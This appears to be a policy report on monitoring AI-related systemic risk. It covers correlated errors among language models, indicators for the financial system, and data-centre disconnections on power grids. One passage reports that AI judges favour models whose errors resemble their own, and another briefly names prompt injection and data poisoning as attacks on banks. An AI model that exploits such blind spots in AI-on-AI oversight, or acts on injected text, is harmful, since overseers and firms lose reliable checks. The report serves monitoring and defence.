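*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, Stanford's public comparison of models, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

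Models from different suppliers agreed on errors only slightly less often than models from the same supplier. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8, from a baseline of about 40%. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. More accurate models agreed more in their errors even when different companies made them, so a bank that replaces its checking model with a more accurate one could end up with more shared errors.

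On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Agreement that close is a reason to ask the suppliers whether they share a model, and it could help a supervisor find dependencies missing from the register of contracts.

Some of the overlap might arise simply because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tackled a related problem, which is that accurate models agree often even if they are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, removes this effect:

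CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and, where possible, uses the probability each model gives to each option. Suppose the bank's two models answered questions with four options and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. Observed agreement would be 88%, expected agreement 81.3% and CAPA 0.36.

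Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. In another experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%. A bank that uses one AI model to review another's work could have the same problem.

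Both studies mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems.

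Statistical models of this type, such as the one in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), give each AI model j a hidden score on every case:

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

U is a factor that all the models share, ξⱼ is model j's own noise, and ρ sets how much the shared factor matters. A model makes an error when its score falls below a threshold. But correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails. If three models are each wrong on 10% of cases and every pair is wrong together on 5%, all three could be wrong on 5% of cases or on none. Chen found that the gap between predicted and observed joint failures widened as the number of models grew. Anyone monitoring many institutions should therefore count joint failures directly.

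The models also failed together more often when they had to write their own answers. On each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options, all the models failed on 10 of the questions. The sizes of these effects need confirmation because the counts are small, AI models graded the free answers, and Chen is the sole author. But many banks and agencies use models to write free text, and multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often models fail together in that work.

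Other studies found similar overlap in more specialised tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research, which used different questions, put the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

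Researchers disagree about how much a model's family affects which errors it makes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates and found strong error correlations, but no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Choosing a second model from another family is sensible, but models from different families shared many errors in both studies, so a bank should test the pair for shared errors before relying on it.

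### Similar answers where none is correct

Many uses of AI have no single correct answer, so monitors cannot count errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

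*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and such answers naturally score low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 70% to 72%. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study passed the 80% mark two to three times as often as these pairs did. Neither study reliably measures how similar people's answers would be, and people also often compare time to a river.

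The criticism is convincing about the scale of the effect, and it means that text similarity is a poor warning sign for monitors. Two credit reports can reach opposite conclusions in nearly the same words, or the same conclusion in quite different words. It is better to extract the decision from each text (lend or refuse, buy or sell) and compare those. Measuring wider effects of similar answers, such as a narrower public debate, requires other indicators.

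### Running the test in one sector

Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard organisers to track correlation between models continuously, since the organisers already have the models' answers. A sector supervisor needs its own test because public leaderboards don't cover its firms' tasks, instructions and data.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether the fraud filters of twelve payment firms fail on the same payments. It collects 1,000 past payments that investigators have confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate, removes personal details, and keeps the cases secret so that developers cannot train on them. An independent reviewer checks the answer key, because a mistake in it would look like an error shared by every filter.

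Each firm runs the cases through the system it uses in practice, with its own instructions to the model, data and usual thresholds. It returns every decision, along with the model's name and version if it knows them. Where practical, it also runs the model alone, which shows how much variety the rest of the system adds. If its system gives varying answers to the same case, the firm runs each case several times.

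The lower the filters' error rates, the more cases the supervisor needs to tell whether they fail in the same way. With error rates of 10%, two filters would both be wrong on about 10 of the 1,000 payments if their errors were independent, and on about 50 if they shared half their errors, which is a difference the supervisor can easily detect. With error rates of 1%, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 5, which are too small for a firm conclusion. The supervisor would then need many more cases, or a separate set of difficult ones. Difficult cases can show whether filters fail alike, but not how often they fail in normal use.

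The supervisor then calculates three figures: the average error rate, the share of cases on which an average pair of filters is wrong together, and the share on which firms handling more than half of all payments are wrong together. It repeats the test after every significant model update, and at fixed intervals in case a vendor has changed a model without notice. Most cases should stay the same from round to round to keep the results comparable, while a smaller set of new ones covers recent types of fraud. The results might look like this:

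| | Before an update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10% | 8% |
| Average pair wrong together | 2% | 4% |
| Firms with most of the payments wrong together | 1% | 4% |

Each firm would have good reason to welcome the update because its own filter had improved, but only the supervisor would see that sector-wide errors had become four times as common.

### From shared errors to harm

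A test on fixed cases may not predict what happens in use. Customers and criminals change their behaviour, and a new type of fraud may get past all the filters or none. Low correlation between failures on past cases is therefore weak evidence of safety under an unusual shock. High correlation is more informative if the firms tested their complete systems, because it means that the firms' own data and procedures did not add enough variety to prevent shared failures.

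Those additions can make outputs less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Private data may make firms' decisions differ more, since two lenders with different repayment data can reach different decisions with the same model. Human review helps only if reviewers sometimes overrule the model, so firms should report how often that happens.

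The harm from shared errors also depends on how institutions interact. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random, although some of those rejected may have been unsuitable. When firms could keep making offers until they filled their posts, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity. In a stock or bond market, similar judgements could instead lead many traders to sell at once, and estimating that risk requires simulating how traders react to each other.

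## Indicators for the financial system

Financial authorities know roughly how many firms use AI. They know much less about what would happen to those firms if a model or supplier failed, and almost nothing about whether AI makes markets move together. Most of their data come from surveys, which count users well but are a poor way to measure how much firms depend on AI.

### What authorities collect

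In the Financial Stability Board's early 2025 survey of its members, most of the 28 respondents said they send firms questionnaires about AI, and the next most common method was research on public data. Over a third of those with supervisory powers also have firms report on AI as part of supervision. Firms can usually decline to take part, and only a little over half of the supervisors that collect such data publish even aggregate results. Some authorities use the EU AI Act's definition of AI, others have written their own, and a few have none, so national figures cannot be combined into an international one.

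| Vulnerability | What authorities collect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | Many ask firms about outside models | Few ask which ones are critical |
| Markets moving together | A few ask firms to rank herding against other risks, or talk to market contacts | These are opinions, not measurements |
| Cyber-attack | Many collect reports of cyber incidents | The reports often don't show whether AI played a part |
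| Model error and weak governance | Many ask about controls and about how firms explain their models' outputs | The answers describe controls without testing them |

None of the respondents collects data more than once a year, so the figures are often old. (The Board also mentions "annual or biannual" reporting, which is consistent with this only if "biannual" means every two years.) If a survey runs every two years, the latest figure is on average a year old, plus the months the authority needs to process it.

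Respondents blamed shifting definitions, the cost of collection and the difficulty of judging which AI services are critical. Many AI companies also fall outside financial regulation. Another obstacle is that the authorities the Board interviewed deliberately favor rules that apply to every technology alike, so a bank may report that its payment system failed without mentioning the language model inside it. This approach makes sense for rules, because a failed payment does the same harm whatever caused it. For monitoring, it would be enough to add one question to the incident form about whether an AI component was involved and whose it was.

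Several respondents also wanted shorter surveys. One authority had a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and attributed it to simple questions that firms with little to report could finish quickly.

### Choosing indicators

The Board gives five criteria for choosing indicators. Each should relate to a known vulnerability, cover different types and sizes of firm, use standard definitions where they exist, be available at regular intervals, and impose no more cost than the risk justifies.

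No single source meets all five criteria. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and whether they plan to within six months. This survey is faster than most sources and costs much less than a purpose-built one. But it covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, and its yes-or-no questions about use don't identify suppliers or fallbacks, so it does poorly on relevance, which should come first. A monitor that already has this timely, inexpensive data may stop looking for a more relevant measure.

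Like job advertisements, patents can miss AI that banks buy instead of developing. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years. AI's share of their patents grew for most of that time, then levelled off in the last three years, just as generative AI was spreading. One likely reason is that banks had begun to buy models instead of inventing them. The Board recommends reading several public indicators together, but that helps only if they have different weaknesses, and research spending can miss purchased AI too.

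### Cyber-attack, governance and fraud

For cyber risk, the Board suggests counting AI-related attacks on financial firms, AI-related incidents inside them and AI incidents at their suppliers. The attacks include prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model through the text it reads, and training-data poisoning. Internal incidents include staff pasting confidential data into an outside chatbot. The Board also proposes a register of how firms use AI for cyber defence.

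Counts of AI-related attacks are the weakest of these indicators, because investigators cannot tell from a fraudulent email whether a model wrote it. The count therefore depends partly on how hard they look, and it can double when they start looking. Incidents at suppliers are more informative, because several banks can confirm which company had the failure and when, and one incident may affect all of them. The Board has published a common format for incident reports, called FIRE, which would make incidents easier to match across countries.

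To monitor governance, an authority could track the share of AI models in firms' inventories, the number of faults its inspectors find in how firms manage AI, and how many decisions firms leave to a model. It should divide the number of faults by the number of inspections. If inspectors visit 20 banks one year and find 30 faults, then visit 40 banks the next year and find 50, the total rises by two thirds but the rate falls from 1.5 to 1.25 faults per bank.

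The Board also worries about misaligned systems, whose objectives or outputs depart from what their developers or users intended. It suggests tracking the share of critical AI systems that don't stay within legal and ethical limits, but concedes that methods for finding such systems are poorly developed. Self-reporting is unlikely to work, because a bank that knew one of its critical systems was breaking the law would presumably fix it before reporting. The reported share would therefore stay near zero whatever the true share was.

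Fraud indicators include the number of cases involving deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) or invented identities. Customer complaints may give the first sign of an increase, although customers often can't tell whether AI was involved. Most fraud is not systemic, but it becomes so if one technique defeats a check that many banks rely on, such as recognising customers by voice. An authority should therefore record both the number of cases and which check failed in each.

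To monitor disinformation, the Board mainly proposes tracking false news that moves investors. For a single bank, it would also help to record how long a false report circulated before the bank answered it and how much depositors withdrew in that time.

### The Bank of England and FCA survey

Britain is one of the countries where AI use in finance is best measured. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, run a survey that the Bank describes as biennial. They published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 86% of the 196 used AI.

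Of the 105 respondents who answered the questions about AI agents, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. Fewer had agents that could act within fixed rules (46%), agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions (22%), or agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement (2%). No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

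Two per cent of 105 firms is two firms. If four firms give the same answer in 2028, the share will have doubled, but the change will be too small to show a trend. The percentage also counts a small adviser the same as a bank that handles a tenth of the country's payments, so the regulators should also ask what value of trades or payments AI agents can initiate.

The figures on suppliers are more worrying. DIGIT reports that outside companies implemented 39% of all AI systems but 53% of those that firms considered highly material, or most important to them. The three largest providers of cloud and computing accounted for 79% of reported relationships. The top three companies selling access to models had a 54% share, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as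 highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans.

The same top-three share can correspond to very different values of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the three largest cloud providers are the same size and all the others are tiny, a combined share of 79% gives an index of about 2,080, equivalent to 4.8 equal suppliers. If one company has nearly all of the 79%, the index is about 6,240, equivalent to 1.6 equal suppliers. Publishing each large provider's share, even without its name, would allow readers to calculate the index. The top-three share also counts relationships without measuring how much depends on each one. When a bank signs up one of the big three as a backup for a smaller provider, measured concentration rises even though the bank becomes safer.

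Firms know less about the AI systems they buy than the ones they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did for outside systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for highly material outside systems. Contracts may provide compensation after a failure, but they don't restore a service such as payments. Controls were also weaker after systems went into use. While 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks or periodic reviews. The second figure deserves more attention because having a policy doesn't mean a firm will detect a model that has started to go wrong.

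Some survey answers are opinions. According to DIGIT, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. These answers show what firms worry about and perhaps where they will spend money, but they are poor evidence of how often attacks succeed.

The survey's most useful finding for a monitor may be that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones, as Lewis Silkin reports. An authority could therefore cover most of the highly material systems in the survey by sending those ten firms a few questions every quarter, and send the full questionnaire every second year. The quarterly questions could ask which model each critical service uses, when the firm last ran the service without that model, and what an agent may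 do unsupervised. They would miss smaller firms that share an obscure supplier, so the full questionnaire would still be necessary.

Because of this concentration, a few large respondents can shift the totals. The share of highly material systems that came from outside companies rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. The total would have risen by the same 18 points if the ten largest respondents had raised their share by 29 points and nobody else had changed. Two or three big banks might also have caused the rise by counting their systems differently.

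### Comparing the survey's editions

Headlines about the survey usually compare its editions, but few of the figures match in definition.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% | Roughly, with different respondents and questions |
| Share implemented by outside companies | 17% of use cases | 33% of use cases | 39% of systems | Roughly, if a system and a use case are similar units |
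| Newer types of AI | – | 17% of use cases (foundation models) | 56% of systems (generative AI) | No |
| Top three in cloud | – | 73% of cloud providers named | 79% of cloud and computing relationships | No, though both are high |
| Top three in models | – | 44% of model providers named | 54% of relationships with companies selling access to models | No |

The earlier figures on adoption and foundation models come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 17% for outside companies in 2022 comes from Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and the 2024 supplier shares come from *BoE/FCA*, a note by the law firm CMS. The survey's subject has also changed: the 2022 edition had "machine learning" in its title, but in 2024 the regulators asked about AI, which they defined as "the simulation of human intelligence by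 machines", according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* (2024).

The 2024 survey had 118 respondents and the 2026 survey had 196, and the new respondents may differ from the firms that answered before. The regulators warned against comparing the two surveys directly. They could solve much of the problem by publishing separate results for the firms that answered both times. Even a small group of repeat respondents would show whether adoption had risen or the sample had changed.

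The choice of which firms to survey can affect the reported adoption rate more than two years of change does. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, while the Bank and FCA's figure at the time was 75%. Larger firms are more likely to adopt AI, and the government's category included estate agents and many other small businesses. The two figures could both be right, but neither measures how much of the financial system would stop if a model failed.

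### Why market correlation is the hardest to track

Supervisors can find supplier dependence in contracts and faulty payments in complaints, but no comparable record shows when AI leads investors to trade alike. Prices move together every day because investors read the same news, so to attribute any of this movement to AI, a supervisor has to estimate how closely prices would have moved together without it.

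Suppose that the orders of fund i on a given day are

xᵢ = aN + bM + eᵢ

where N is the news, M is an extra push that a shared AI model gives to every fund that uses it, and eᵢ is the fund's own judgement. If these three are independent, N and M each have a variance of 1 and eᵢ has a variance of σ², the correlation between two funds' orders is

ρ = (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + σ²)

The correlation is 0.40 when a² = 0.3, b² = 0.1 and σ² = 0.6. It is the same when a² = 0.4, b² = 0 and σ² is unchanged, although no shared model then has any influence. A supervisor who sees only the orders can't tell these two markets apart. The supervisor also can't assume that b stays the same, because a model that has little influence on quiet days might have a great deal when everyone asks it whether to sell.

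People also complicate monitoring, because a trade will look entirely human if an analyst asks a chatbot about a company and then places the order herself. The Financial Stability Board said in 2017 that such risks were difficult to monitor, and its 2025 report still has no direct indicator. Direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact or results from stress tests, were not available, so the Board offers three proxies.

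- The number of firms using each popular model, or the same training data. A supervisor can collect this, but models from different companies also share errors, so the number can understate how alike firms' decisions are.
- The statistical link between AI use and price swings or correlations in a particular market. Funds that adopt AI early may simply be funds that trade more, or that prefer volatile shares, so the link may have nothing to do with AI.
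- How much autonomy firms give AI in trading, lending and investment. This captures the loss of a human who might have hesitated, but misses the analyst who follows the chatbot's advice.

The third proxy is probably the easiest to improve, since the British survey already covers autonomy. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2026 that its consortium of outside practitioners is also studying what happens as AI moves into credit assessment and trading.

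### Trading during ChatGPT outages

An outage can get around this problem because it removes the model while the news continues. In the example above, if the shared model goes down and the funds fall back on the news and their own judgement, the correlation drops from 0.40 to 0.33 in the market that depended on the model and stays at 0.40 in the other market.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao used this idea to study ChatGPT outages. They found that outages were associated with trading volume and other market measures, and the Financial Stability Board calls these associations robust. Individual investors don't cause outages and can't foresee them, so differences between people who use AI and people who don't are much less likely to explain the results.

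If dramatic news draws so many users to a chatbot that it fails, the news, rather than the outage, may still explain a change in trading at that time. Outages with an internal cause are better evidence. OpenAI's outage in December 2024, for example, began with a faulty monitoring tool and had no obvious connection with the markets.

The larger limitation is that these measurements don't show whether ChatGPT's users trade alike. Suppose a thousand investors would each normally make one trade with a dealer, and all of them stop when the chatbot goes down. Volume falls by a thousand trades whether all of them would have bought, which would be herding, or half would have bought and half sold. An outage on an ordinary day also doesn't show what would happen in a panic. The study covers only ChatGPT, so its estimate would be too low if users switched to a competitor. The working paper dates from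 2024, before the agents in the 2026 British survey.

A market supervisor that can identify who placed each order could take the method further. It would ask trading firms which model they use and then compare users with non-users before and during each outage:

effect = (users during outage − users before) − (non-users during outage − non-users before)

The test compares how the correlation of orders within each group changes during an outage. If it falls from 0.40 to 0.33 among users and stays at 0.35 among non-users, the shared model probably accounts for the 0.07 difference. If it falls by 0.07 in both groups, something else in the market caused the drop. A reliable result would require several outages, and someone has to record their exact start and end times, which takes little effort.

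The Board wrote in October 2025 that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. This is less reassuring than it sounds because few authorities collect the data that could reveal an effect. The British survey is somewhat more reassuring because so few firms expect to let agents execute trades. For now, the more plausible danger is that many people follow similar advice.

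### Exposure to AI investment

A fall in AI share prices can also hurt banks that use no AI, so this exposure needs its own indicators. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 names conditions that could make such a fall worse, including debt, borrowed money in stock markets, and share indices that depend on a few companies.

The Bank reported that AI companies' use of credit markets had accelerated rapidly and that the pace of investment was historically unprecedented. The companies were issuing bonds and borrowing through private credit (loans from funds instead of banks) and structured finance (debts packaged for sale to investors). There was little sign yet that they were crowding out other borrowers. To track this borrowing, an authority needs to know how much new debt there is, when it falls due and who holds it. Bond issues are public, but figures are least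 complete for private loans, whose opacity worries the Bank most.

Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, turns a fall in prices into forced sales. Suppose that a hedge fund has £20 million of its own and borrows £80 million to hold £100 million of AI shares. It has five times as much invested as it owns. If the shares fall by 10%, it holds £90 million of shares and only £10 million of its own money. To return to five times, it has to sell £40 million of shares. In general, an investor with capital E and leverage L who wants to keep L constant after a price change r must trade

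L(L − 1) × r × E

and the sales may push prices down further. The formula also covers leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise investors a multiple of a market's daily return and so have to restore their leverage every day. The Bank noted rapid growth in the assets of such funds and a significant rise in hedge funds' leverage in equity markets. Because the required sales grow roughly with the square of leverage, an average can hide the danger. Two funds of equal size with leverage of 1 and 9 must sell 3.6 times as much in total as two funds with leverage of 5 and 1, although the average rises only from 3 to 5.

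Index concentration exposes people who never chose AI shares to losses on them. If AI companies make up 40% of an index and their shares fall by 30%, the index and any pension fund that tracks it fall by 12%, even if every other share holds its value. Index weights are published daily. But concentration can rise because the companies earn more or because investors overpay for their shares, and the Bank found both rising earnings and stretched valuations. On its own, the indicator measures how widely a fall in AI shares would spread but doesn't help predict one.

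The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 raises a further concern, that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests £10 billion in an AI company that then spends £8 billion of it on the investor's chips. The chip maker's sales rise by £8 billion although no outside customer has paid for anything, and investors may value both companies more highly as a result. If the AI company then fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. A useful indicator is the share of a supplier's revenue that comes from companies it has invested in. Analysts can sometimes estimate this share from published accounts, but the accounts don't always name customers.

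In July the Bank noted that markets expect growth from AI to help governments carry their debts. If investors lost faith in that growth, government bonds could fall along with shares, and funds that hold bonds as protection against a stock market crash would be less protected than they expected. Hedge funds that trade in both markets could also push bond prices down by selling bonds to cover losses on shares.

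The financial system has coped so far. According to the November report, investors' expectations about AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July and some market moves had been amplified, but spillovers between markets had been limited. This is evidence that the system can withstand moderate shocks, but weaker evidence that it could withstand a collapse, in which lenders might demand their money back from many leveraged funds at once.

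Banks can also be exposed to the same AI company as both investors and customers. A fall in AI share prices could leave a model supplier unable to raise money, and banks would then lose a service as well as an investment. An authority can look for this overlap by counting the critical services that depend on suppliers needing new outside funding within a year.

### Usable indicators

The lead times below are rough judgements, because there have been too few failures to test them.

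| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Lead time | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of highly material AI systems from outside companies | Bank of England and FCA survey | Every two years | Months to years | A few large firms dominate the total |
| Critical services with no recently tested exit plan | Short questionnaire to the largest firms | Quarterly, if an authority asks | Months to years | Firms assess their own tests |
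| Value of trades and payments that agents can initiate | Same questionnaire | Quarterly, if an authority asks | Months | Misses people who follow a model's advice |
| Change in the correlation of users' orders during outages | Trading records and outage times | After each outage | Unknown | Says little about behaviour in a panic |
| Incidents at AI suppliers | Firms' incident reports | As they happen | None for the first failure, possibly some for the next | Reports may not mention AI |
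| AI companies' debt and its due dates | Bond data, lenders' reports | At issue for bonds, later for private loans | Months to years | Private loans are hard to see |
| Leverage of funds that hold AI shares | Supervisors' data, stability reports | Twice a year in the Bank's reports | Weeks to months | Averages hide the most indebted funds |
| AI companies' share of stock indices | Index providers | Daily | None reliable | Rises with real success too |
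| Suppliers' revenue from companies they have invested in | Company accounts | Quarterly or yearly | Months to years | Accounts may not name customers |

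## Indicators for power grids and other physical infrastructure

AI can make infrastructure vulnerable both by adding load and by helping to control it. Power grids come to depend on the behaviour of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, so even a utility that uses no AI can be vulnerable to the data centres it supplies. Where AI does work that operators used to do themselves, they may struggle when it stops. Grid authorities have learned a great deal about data centres since 2024, but none regularly measures how much of the grid AI controls.

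### How a routine fault disconnects data centres

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. When demand suddenly falls, the frequency of the current rises above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they have less experience with losing the same amount of demand.

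On 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of load almost at once. According to the American Public Power Association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, compared this to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes the sequence of events.

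1. A lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.
2. Protective equipment cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds, as it should.
3. Many faults are temporary, so the equipment automatically switched the line back on to see whether this one had gone. It had not, and repeated attempts from both ends of the line brought the total to six voltage dips in 82 seconds.
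4. At each dip, backup systems in the data centres took over to protect the computers. Those that use batteries usually return to the grid within moments. Those that use a flywheel and a diesel engine usually stay off it until someone switches them back by hand.
5. Some data centres also count the dips. Typically, three within a minute make a site move to backup power and stay there until its staff reconnect it. The first three dips came within 16 seconds, and about 1,260 MW left at the third and did not return for hours.

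The grid coped easily. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage at 7% above normal, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off voltage-support equipment. The vulnerability came from combining two sensible settings, one that made the line try to reconnect automatically after a fault and one that made data centres count voltage dips. This was a common-mode failure, because the dips from one line reached many sites that followed similar rules.

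NERC found that data centres accounted for all of the lost load, but did not report how much of it came from AI. That share matters little here, because a site's reaction depends on its power equipment rather than on what its computers are doing. AI matters mainly because it drives much of the growth in data-centre load.

A monitor cannot expect data centres to report these events unprompted, because from the owner's point of view the backup system worked. POWER Magazine points out that nothing that happens on the grid appears as a problem in a data centre's own log.

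### The larger loss of July 2026

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The lost demand raised the voltage, which made a second group, using 1,099 MW, disconnect as well. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by 3.8%. This was PJM's largest event of this kind, about two and a half times the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the limit is 30 minutes.

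The second group disconnected because the first group did, which makes its disconnection a cascade. Settings for high voltage also matter, because a study limited to sites that cannot tolerate low voltage would have missed more than a quarter of the load that disconnected.

Even the size of the event depends on how the loss is measured. The two groups add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, perhaps because some load returned or other customers used more. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, close to the first group alone. Comparisons over time should use the same measure for each event.

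*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the likely cause as ride-through performance, or how well a site stays connected during a brief disturbance. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected too readily, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

### From voluntary advice to rules

NERC started by recommending practices to grid companies in September 2025 and asking what they were doing. It concluded from their answers that most lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC (2026) also acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the losses.

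In May 2026 it issued its most serious type of alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), for only the third time in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Grid companies had to report by 3 August on seven actions, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to carry the actions out. For a monitor, the alert's most useful part is its list of data to collect from each site:

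- the lowest and highest expected demand in each season
- the settings of backup systems, including the voltages at which the site leaves the grid and returns
- how fast its demand can rise and fall
- how much of its power goes to computers and how much to cooling
- what it is for, such as AI training, answering users' requests or mining cryptocurrency.

The last item matters because sites with different uses can behave differently. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes sudden disconnections and large oscillations in demand within seconds, which leave operators little or no time to respond.

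On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of 2026. NERC's (2026) draft standards cover modelling data, communication with operators and the recording of disturbances. PJM does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. Grid operators should therefore have better information about how data centres will react to a fault before any standard requires data centres to ride through one.

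The draft standards also cover fewer sites than NERC's earlier draft registration criteria. In April, the criteria applied to sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts. By October, the draft standards applied from 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Ten separate 40 MW data centres near the same line could drop 400 MW together, and the standards would cover none of them.

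NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's include ride-through rules meant to prevent a repeat of the 22 July disconnections (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would require an existing site to comply if its owner expanded it to 50 MW or otherwise changed it substantially. Sites that disconnected in July may therefore keep their old settings for some time.

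### The Texas pause and the problem of forecasting

Texas acted more abruptly. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reported that Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August 2026 of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), paused its first group study of large projects the same day and stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that this pause had ended. A separate halt to environmental permits ran from September to mid-November, and some news reports mistook its end for the end of both.

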